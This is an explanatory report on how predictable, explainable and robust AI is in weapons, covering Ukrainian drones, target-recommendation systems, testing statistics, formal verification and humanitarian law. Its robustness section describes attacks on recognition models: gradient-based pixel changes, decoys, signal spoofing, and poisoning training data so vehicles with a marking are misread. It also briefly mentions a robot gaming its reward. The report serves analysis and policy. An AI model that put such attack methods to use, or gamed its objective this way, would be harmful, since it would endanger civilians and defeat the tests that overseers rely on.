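# Predictability and Explainability of AI in Weapons, and What They Mean for International Security

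## Weapons that use AI and the terms of the debate

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, to steer weapons towards them and, in some systems, to begin an attack that no person has individually approved. Much of this software consists of machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from patterns fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Users often cannot predict what such a program will do in conditions that differ from its tests, and often nobody, including its engineers, can explain a particular output. The debate over predictability and explainability is about how much these problems matter in a weapon and how far engineering or law can address them.

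An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. Neither kind of system needs AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, reported in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that the weapons then selecting their own targets generally ran on simple, rule-based software. Machine learning lets a weapon recognise a wider range of things, but it also makes it harder to understand how the weapon reaches its outputs.

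### Three uses of AI in force

In Ukraine, radio jamming has driven much of the work on drones that recognise their targets, because a drone that depends on its pilot's signal is useless once the signal is lost. The simplest remedy is last-mile targeting, which the Kyiv Independent describes as follows. The pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works, and the drone keeps it in view and flies into it after the link fails, so the software only tracks a target the pilot has chosen. Long-range strike drones automate more. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that onboard cameras scan roads, rivers and the contours of the land, and software compares them with stored satellite images to locate the drone. For the final approach, the onboard computer takes over from manual guidance and analyses live video to identify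 military equipment.

Other drones select the target as well. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI models, in the wreckage of one such drone, along with unencrypted object-recognition software. According to *Smart weapons*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian units use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and the ministry wants every drone at the front to have both technologies.

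Air-defence systems that engage automatically are much older. Missiles and shells can arrive faster than a crew can deliberate, so these systems have a mode in which they fire without human approval. According to the ICRC, the weapon fires if its sensors detect an incoming object moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain kind of trajectory. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that such weapons are comparatively easy to judge because the user knows roughly where the force will fall, works on the spot and can switch the system off, and because the only targets are munitions in the sky. Even so, the ICRC records cases in which air-defence systems shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could intervene.

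A decision-support system that proposes targets leaves the decision with people but shapes the information they see when they make it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such military software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train it on data. One of their examples, Palantir's MetaConstellation, merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Machine-learning models then pick out vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, and analysts can query the system in plain English.

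Some decision-support systems also nominate targets. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, recounts investigative reports that the Israeli military used target-generation systems in Gaza. Israel has said little about how the systems work, and maintains that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. That involvement can be less effective because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

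### How a machine-learning model gets its behaviour

Suppose engineers want a program that finds tanks in drone video. They collect thousands of images and have people label each one "tank" or "no tank". They then set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the score the network produces for an image is meaningless.

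A training program runs a labelled image through the network, measures the gap between the score and the label, and calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have narrowed the gap. It then moves each weight a small step in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the scores match the labels closely. The engineers test the network on images not used in training and, if the results satisfy them, freeze the weights and load them onto the drone. In use, the network scores each video frame with the same arithmetic, and the surrounding software acts on the score, for instance by steering towards anything that scores above 0.9.

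No one writes down what a tank looks like. People choose the images, labels, training procedure and threshold, but the rule that separates tanks from everything else is the network's final set of weights, which would print out as pages of unlabeled numbers. If every tank in the training images stood on snow, the network might respond mainly to snow, and the engineers would find out only when a test or a mission included a tank on grass. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data it encounters in use.

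With an older air-defence rule, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares an object's speed with a limit. The software in the wreckage that Katola describes is a less clear case. Readable code can show which kinds of object the makers listed as targets. But if a trained network recognises the objects, the code will not show what in a picture produces a high score.

The ICRC also describes two training methods that do not use labels. In unsupervised learning, the program sorts data into categories of its own. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions and a formula scores the results. Reinforcement learning can produce odd solutions. Developers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground, and it learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. In most civilian applications, training stops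 before deployment. Some systems keep adjusting in use, so the model in the field is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are made by the same process on a far larger scale. Wood and colleagues report that vendors advertise them for military uses that include briefings and draft reports. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the phrase "predictability problem" to describe how people struggle to anticipate what such models will do in deployment, even when the models function as designed.

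### The vocabulary

Predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's actions and their effects before they use it. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of activating it in particular circumstances. Other writers make a similar distinction between technical and operational predictability.

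Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task under the conditions it was designed for. It differs from predictability because, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, a failure can itself be predictable. A sensor meant for all-weather use that cuts out whenever it rains is unreliable but predictable. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change or an opponent interferes.

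Explainability is how far someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms a person can understand and use. If a drone has struck a bus, for example, the explanation might be that the luggage on the roof resembled the rocket launchers in the training images. Interpretability is how far engineers can inspect and understand the model's internal workings, from pixels to score. A system can be explainable without being interpretable, since a second program may supply an explanation even if nobody understands the model itself, though that explanation may not be faithful to how the model works. Traceability is whether records allow investigators to reconstruct the system's data, design and decisions afterwards, including which images were used in training, which version of the software the drone was running and who set the threshold. Even with good records, the model may remain a black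 box, an opaque system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose route from one to the other nobody understands.

Marijan treats explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of "transparency", and finds that governments calling for transparency mean different things by it. Some mean that states should disclose information about how they test their systems and how those systems function. Others mean only that a military's own commanders should understand what they are using.

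### Four cases

The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine to distinguish between senses of predictability. The same example illustrates the difference between predictability and understanding, which are easy to confuse.

The trigger of a simple pressure mine is both predictable and understood. The mine explodes when something above a certain weight presses on it, so anyone can follow the mechanism and say in advance what it will do.

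A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine knows how it works but not who will step on it or when. The victim may be an enemy the next morning or a child ten years later. The mine's effects are unpredictable because they depend on what happens around it, and the ICRC connects this kind of unpredictability with the harm to civilians that led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC finds the same pattern in loitering weapons that circle until they detect a radar signal. The user knows exactly what triggers them, but not which radar they will hit or whether civilians will be near it.

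A well-tested neural network in a stable setting is predictable but opaque. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood imagines a military system that nobody can understand but that has worked as intended across a very wide range of test conditions. Wood argues that people would have good grounds to call it capable and reliable, much as handlers come to trust a trained dog without knowing its reasons. The argument is weaker the less the tests resemble the battlefield, and Wood accepts that an opaque system is always partly unpredictable to its user.

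The last case is a drone that searches a town with a trained recognition model. Its user cannot foresee which vehicles and people will cross its path or which of their features will push the model's score over the threshold, so the drone is neither predictable nor understood. A smaller incident suggests how this looks to an observer. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, veer off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A viewer cannot tell from the footage why it veered off.

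The cases suggest that unpredictability and opacity need separate remedies. A perfect explanation of the mine's trigger would not have protected anyone who walked over it. A long record of relevant tests can support a forecast of how a weapon will behave, even if nobody can explain why it behaves that way.

### The 2020 UNIDIR study

In September 2020, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, published Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, an early study of the two problems together. The study starts from the premise that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can follow. Holland Michel then asks what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system, what role the two qualities play in developing, using and assessing military AI, what level of each is appropriate for a given use,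 and how to assure it. In *Mystery Machines* (2020), its announcement of the study, UNIDIR referred to a "black box dilemma" and acknowledged that the central terms were still ambiguous, although diplomats had been relying on them for some time.

The question about the appropriate level has proved the most useful, because it replaces a yes-or-no test with a matter of degree and circumstance. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarised the finding that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, since they depend on the machine, the environment and the operator's capacity to understand the system. The same drone might be predictable enough over open sea with a crew that has trained on it for months, but far less predictable over a city with a new crew. Spazian and colleagues also judged that weapons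 performing every step of a mission autonomously were in all likelihood not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The war in Ukraine has since weakened their judgement about technical feasibility, but has no bearing on the legal one.

### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, seeks to balance the necessity of weakening an adversary against the wish to minimise unnecessary suffering, according to *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020). Its rule of distinction requires parties to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything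 feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it proves unlawful.

A weapon that performs well technically does not necessarily satisfy these rules. Wood gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never checks whether civilians are nearby. Proportionality will often require an attacker to hold fire even when the weapon could easily hit its target. Before fielding a new weapon, states that are party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, must also review whether it could be used lawfully, as Article 36 of the Protocol requires.

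The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular arms, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems does the detailed work. The group first met in 2017, and by 2020 its topics included reliability and predictability. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties instructed the GGE to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

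## Predictability: what can be known before use

A weapon can be technically predictable without being operationally predictable. Technical predictability is how closely its performance in use matches its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well its user can anticipate its next action and the effect of that action. Suppose a drone identified 97 of every 100 military vehicles in trials and keeps to that rate at the front. Its performance is technically predictable, but the soldier who launches it along a road still cannot tell which truck it will target or who will be near that truck.

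*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that anticipating every step of an AI system is impractical and may even be undesirable, because people want outputs they could not have produced themselves. This is sensible for a drone's route around a storm, but less persuasive for the attack itself, when the user has to judge the effect on anyone nearby.

### Known rates and unforeseen errors

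An error rate describes many uses of a weapon, not a single one. If a weapon fails in 1% of uses and an army launches it 500 times, the army should expect about five failures, and the chance of having none is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. But the crew can't use the rate to predict whether a particular launch will fail. In UNIDIR's announcement of a later study on data problems, Holland Michel called such failures "known unknowns" and described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

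*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts AI failures, which depend on context, with mechanical failures, which typically follow a repeatable pattern. The contrast can be overstated, since nobody can predict which shell in a crate will be a dud either. But an engineer who cuts open a dud will probably find a familiar fault and know what to look for in the other shells. When a recognition model mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, engineers learn much less about what other mistakes it might make.

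A system can be unpredictable even if nothing in it is random. A network with frozen weights is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but a drone's camera almost never delivers exactly the same picture twice. Even for colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and the only sure way to learn the output for any other image is to run the network on it. The ICRC finds that even rule-based software is not predictable in the broad sense, because it is complex and its environment varies.

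*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) traces much of the unpredictability of frozen systems to training data that represent the problem badly. It adds that recurrent models, which carry information from earlier inputs in an internal state, can produce different results for two identical video frames if different frames came before them.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a weapon passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

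After 300 clean trials, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To say it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take almost seven months at one every ten minutes, day and night. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n for n trials, so a team that has seen one failure in 300 trials needs roughly 175 more clean ones before it can claim a rate below 1%.

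The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Three hundred passes over the same truck on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one. Whether the trials resemble those conditions is harder to check, and the ICRC points out that testers cannot know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have covered.

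Test results can also become poor evidence of how a weapon will perform elsewhere if engineers use them to tune it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that engineers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. As they correct the faults they find there, they tune the weapon to the test site. Its scores at the site improve, but its performance in a tropical or East Asian setting may get worse.

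### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Most of a good detector's detections can still be false if the objects it looks for are rare. For example, a detector might flag 95% of the military objects it views (its sensitivity) and 1% of the civilian ones (its false-alarm rate). If it views 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military, it will flag an average of 9.5 military objects and 9.9 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of its detections will be false.

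The same detector gives very different results in other places:

| Military objects among 1,000 | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

If b is the share of objects that are military, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of detections that are correct is s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)). Only b differs between the three rows, and it depends on where and when the detector is used. A manufacturer's test on a range with as many tanks as tractors would correspond to the top row, while a drone searching a town might correspond to the bottom one.

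Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the detector flags an object, but the detector will then miss more real targets. For even half of the detections in the bottom row to be correct at 95% sensitivity, they would need a false-alarm rate just under 0.1%. Under the 3/n rule, they would have to test the detector on more than 3,000 varied civilian objects without a false alarm to show that it had reached that rate.

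This supports the conclusion of *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that reliability assessments are more useful for guiding particular uses of a weapon than for approving or rejecting it for all uses. A person who checks each detection can remove many of the false ones if they have enough time and information to question the machine's output.

### Consistency across repeated tries

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* accepts that unpredictability may be inherent in language models but argues that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Thorough evaluation includes asking the same thing more than once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136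 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

The researchers asked every model each question six times. They used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

Some drop is expected, because small error rates add up over 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have completed a family without a mistake about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors clustered on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions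 that it sometimes got right. Testers will find a consistent error if they happen to ask a question that triggers it, but they can miss an intermittent error even then, and it can appear later.

Among the 12 best models, failing one question also only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three questions. Human performance was also a poor guide to the models' errors, since questions that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester had missed.

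These figures do not carry over directly to weapons. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. The models are also general-purpose systems answering questions about text and still images, while a drone's recognition model does one narrow job. But errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the most common mistakes were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects.

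The study also contains a real example of the testing bound. Most of the models got at least one answer right in all 136 families. The 95% interval for that perfect score still runs from 97.3% to 100%, because 136 results without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of two or three percent.

### Simulation and field trials

Simulation is the cheapest way to add trials. A computer can run thousands of virtual attacks, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as an attack in which a crowd walks in front of the target at the last second. But 30,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only in the simulated world. The ICRC notes that an accurate simulation requires its designers to know all the critical scenarios and how to recreate them, and that checking its accuracy can become an endless task. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wants developers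 to collect live data alongside their digital models, to validate and correct the models.

Field trials expose the actual sensor to weather, dust and vibration, and can include the crew that will use the weapon. These trials are slow, so they rarely capture uncommon events. According to the ICRC, self-driving cars may need millions or billions of kilometres of testing to gather enough data on such events, and even then some scenarios will be missing.

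The US Department of Defense has separate guidance for developmental and operational testing. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building and correcting a system. It calls for repeated evaluation as capabilities grow, because these systems remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for live-fire testing and for operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic military use. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) noted that the US directive then in force let officials seek a waiver from testing requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not from the legal review.

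More testing does not help much if the methods do not suit the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, with a focus on agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks over several steps. It identifies eight assumptions built into established methods, including that testers can specify the system, that it stays stable, and that results for its parts hold for the whole. It concludes that test results may satisfy an official process without justifying predictions about how the system will behave in the field. This conclusion applies less strongly to a recognition model with one fixed task, which fits the assumptions better.

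### Limits during use

Designers can also restrict what a weapon does, whatever its model outputs. Ordinary code can keep the warhead from arming outside a set area or end the mission after 20 minutes. The ICRC finds that limits on an autonomous system's task, environment, duration and area make the consequences of using it more predictable. Consequences are easier to predict in the air and at sea than on land because conditions vary less.

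These limits mainly improve operational predictability. The user still does not know which vehicle the drone will attack, but knows where and when an attack could happen. A well-chosen box also changes the base rate. If it contains few civilian vehicles, the detector's results shift from those at the bottom of the table towards those at the top.

Code that keeps a system within set limits does not help the model tell a tank from a tractor within them. A fail-safe that stops the system in unfamiliar conditions needs a way to recognise those conditions, and stopping can itself cause harm. The ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car that stops while travelling at speed on a busy highway. An armed drone that shuts down in flight could also cause harm when it comes down.

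### Formal verification

Testing covers only the inputs that someone has tried, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. For example, if a single unit of a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This proves that the result is positive for every input in those ranges, even though there are infinitely many.

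A program called a verifier takes ranges like these and calculates the range of values they can produce at each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, every input in the range will get the correct label. Often the calculated ranges are too wide to show whether this is true. The verifier can then split the problem into smaller cases and try again, but the number of cases can grow too large to check in the time available.

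Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which guards against the kind of tuning that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. One of these networks labelled 85.37% of 10,000 small test images correctly. For 60.28% of the images, the verifier that won the competition could prove that the answer stayed correct when any pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. In 14.33% of the checks, it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds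 without an answer. Over six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time.

Mud on a tank's hull changes an image by far more than two brightness steps. The competition's other vision tasks are also limited. One uses a cut-down object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and another tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same under camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

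Verification is more informative when a network has few inputs and engineers can state the requirement in numbers. A long-standing task in the verification competition involves 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's state, so a verifier can check a rule over whole ranges of flight situations. A weapon's steering might be verifiable in the same way. Target recognition is harder to verify because there is no written rule for what a tank looks like, and so no general statement to prove.

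A proof may also not apply to the network as it runs on a real computer, because chips round numbers. Until 2026 the competition allowed for rounding in a way that could in principle have counted contradictory answers from two tools as both correct. The organisers have tightened the rule, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on how the network is run. They call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

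### Updates and learning after deployment

Test results apply to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining a model changes its weights, so 300 failure-free trials of the old version do not bound the failure rate of the new one. Kelly and colleagues estimated that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 49.7% of question families without a slip and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 73.7%, so the earlier score would have been a poor forecast of the later one. During the study, Google retired a model that the researchers had used to build the test and redirected requests to its successor. An armed force that relied on a supplier's online model could have its software replaced in the same way.

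Rerunning old tests on each new version will catch some new faults. The tests lose value if developers train on them, which is why Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Armed forces have good reason to update their systems often, since an opponent will change its camouflage and tactics. In a presentation, DOT&E (2024) described weapon systems "built to change over time" and called for testing throughout their life.

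A system that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version to test. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* argues that foreseeing such a system's actions requires knowing what it has learned as well as how it generally works, and that its designers cannot control what it encounters after they release it. Ten identical drones that each learned in a different sector could end up behaving differently. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a US study that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". The ICRC cites a chatbot that kept learning from the public after its release and soon began expressing extremist views.

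Freezing the weights avoids this problem, but the model then cannot adapt as the battlefield changes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that performance can decline after deployment in ways that operators cannot detect. Where testers cannot produce the evidence they need, Richard and colleagues propose that organisations define the conditions under which an assurance expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a drone, those conditions might include a new software version, a different camera or a move to another region.

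## Robustness: unfamiliar conditions and hostile interference

Test results can predict a weapon's behavior only if it is used in conditions similar to the tests, and in war the conditions are often different. Fighting moves to places nobody planned for and damages both sensors and the objects they observe, while the enemy has reason to change its appearance and tactics. Civilian AI seldom faces such an opponent. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* points out that pedestrians have no reason to fool a self-driving car, whereas soldiers work hard to blend into foliage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean the rapid drop in performance that often occurs when AI encounters conditions outside its training data, including changes that a person would expect not to matter.

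### How a recogniser fails in a new place

Suppose engineers train a neural network to recognise military vehicles using drone video of farmland in summer, and the drone attacks anything the network scores above 0.9. The network adds up the evidence for "military vehicle" into a raw score z, then converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A score of 0.9 corresponds to a z of about 2.2.

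In a desert, the background around every vehicle is different. If the network relied partly on dark wheel tracks through green crops to detect vehicles, it may miss more of them where those tracks are absent. It may also mistake more objects for vehicles, such as rocks with hard shadows, which the farmland didn't have.

Fog weakens the edges in the picture. A tank with a z of 3 scores 0.95 in clear weather, but if fog lowers z to 2, the score drops to 0.88 and the drone flies past it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that fog, rain, snow and darkness can significantly weaken optical and infrared sensors, and that radar and acoustic detection also have limits.

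Damage can cause both missed targets and false identifications. A working tank with half its outline missing may score too low, while a burnt-out hull with an intact outline may still score 0.95. Camouflage nets break up outlines, and inflatable decoys reproduce them. CSIS is inconsistent about decoys. Its summary credits AI software with countering decoys that deceive the human eye, but a later passage describes decoys as confusing both algorithms and operators.

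Training gives the network an estimate of P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct label for image x. New terrain or weather changes P(x), the mix of images, and a move from a front line to a town changes P(y), how common targets are. But if an army starts to carry ammunition in the same white vans that bakeries use, military and civilian vehicles look alike and P(y | x) itself changes, so the same picture now needs a different label. More pictures of vans won't help, because the pictures don't show what the vans are carrying.

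Some errors are much cruder. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video of an October 2020 sales demonstration in which an executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

### Why confidence can stay high

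A recogniser that chooses between several labels usually attaches a percentage to its choice, and an operator could easily take this for the chance that the choice is right. The percentage typically comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw score z_i for each label i, and softmax divides e^(z_i) by the sum of e^z over all the labels. With raw scores of 6 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor", "tank" gets 97.6%.

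The percentages depend only on the differences between the raw scores. An object unlike anything in the training data might produce little evidence for any label, with scores of 1, −3 and −4, and "tank" would still get 97.6%. The percentages must add up to 100% across the existing labels, which leaves no share for "something else". Engineers can add a label for other objects, but it needs training examples, and they cannot collect examples of everything.

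Training can also inflate confidence. The measured error keeps shrinking as the correct label's score moves further ahead of the others, so training keeps widening that lead even after the model gets the answer right. Doubling the raw scores in the example raises the confidence from 97.6% to 99.96% without any new evidence. Engineers can rescale the scores until about 90% of the detections reported at 90% confidence are correct. But they do this using test images, and in a new region the display may still read 90% when only 60% of those detections are correct.

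A separate program can look for unfamiliar inputs. One common method compares the network's internal values for a new image with its values for the training images, and flags the image if they are far apart. Suppose such a program flags 80% of unfamiliar images and mistakenly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 80 of them along with 45 familiar ones, and misses 20 unfamiliar images. If the drone moves to a region where 900 in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the program flags 725 images. This is a clear warning to the commander that the drone isn't suited to the region, but the program still misses 180 unfamiliar images.

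The program flags unfamiliar images, so it can miss errors on things that look familiar, such as the white van full of ammunition or a good decoy. A flag is also useful only if the drone can respond sensibly to it. With a working video link, the drone can refer the image to its pilot. When jamming cuts the link, it can only carry on or abort, and jamming is the main reason for giving the drone its own recogniser. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (2026) lists poor handling of uncertainty among the weaknesses that AI-enabled weapons will share with self-driving cars.

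### Known Unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) approaches the problem through the data a system collects in the field. To perform as intended, the system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used to build and test it. According to Spazian and colleagues, the most common problems are incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment.

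A camera that sees the cab of a lorry but not the people sitting in the back supplies incomplete data. Poor quality can have a trivial cause. According to Law in Action, Holland Michel warned that in a particular light even a speck of dust on a sensor might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military. False data can come from a faulty instrument or from an enemy. Law in Action gives an example of discrepancy, a weapon developed with examples of Russian uniforms that is less reliable against Chinese ones. Outdated data produce a discrepancy that grows with time. Euromaidan Press reported that some Ukrainian drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images. These drones depend on the ground still looking as it did when the images were taken.

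A system's errors can also mislead the people who rely on it. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on the rating might not know it was wrong or have time to check it. A crew can watch for a fault that tests have revealed, such as a camera that confuses trees with people. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people and no test included radiators, the crew has no reason to doubt the sensor until after the attack.

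Holland Michel calls such failures impossible to anticipate, which is too strong for whole categories but more convincing for particular cases. Any engineer can foresee trouble with fog or decoys, but trouble with one kind of roof in one kind of light is harder to predict. Technical remedies are also imperfect. Spazian and colleagues note that backup measures can make a system more complex or encourage automation bias.

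### How an opponent causes errors

During training, a program calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. An attacker can use nearly the same calculation to work out how each pixel should change to increase it. Each change can be tiny because the effects add up across many pixels. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 brightness values. A simplified network might only multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. If its weights average 0.05 in size, shifting every value by 2 steps out of 255 in the most harmful direction moves the raw score by 8,112 × (2/255) × 0.05, or about 3.2. That is enough to lower a tank's score from 0.95 to about 0.45, although a person would see no difference in the image.

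Real networks are more complicated, but image recognisers in general share this weakness. Developers can train a network to resist such changes, but this only reduces the problem.

An enemy can alter what a drone's camera sees, though it normally can't edit the pixels inside the camera. Popular Science recounts two civilian experiments. In one, researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In the other, a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple led a recognition program to classify the apple as an iPod. Both results are several years old and concern particular products, so they show that such deception is possible but not how often it would work against a current weapon.

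Jamming and spoofing attack the signals a system depends on. A jammer drowns out a radio or satellite signal with noise, and the loss is usually obvious. A spoofer transmits a false signal that looks genuine, so a drone may compute the wrong position without any sign of a fault.

An opponent can also interfere during development by adding misleading examples to the weapon's training data. If the examples teach the network to misread only vehicles with a certain marking, tests without that marking will not reveal the fault. The source of the data therefore matters. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers use data from social media, where anyone can post, as well as their own battlefield recordings. An opponent can also interfere by gaining access to a developer's computers. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International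 Peace* that cybersecurity vulnerabilities expose military AI to adversarial attacks.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely repeated figures on AI-guided drones come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS based these figures on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, not on trials. It describes the gain as three to four times, though its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8. It also reports that one or two drones now often achieve what used to take eight or nine. This may not be separate evidence, because it is roughly what the success rates imply: at a 10–15% chance per drone, each hit takes seven to ten drones on average.

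The estimated benefit of AI guidance depends on which pilots it is compared with. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap, manually flown drones usually succeed in 10–15% of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. Compared with those skilled pilots, AI guidance multiplies success by between 1.4 and 2.7. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the success rate of manually controlled drones in general had fallen to the same 30–50%. The two accounts can't both be right about the average pilot in the same period.

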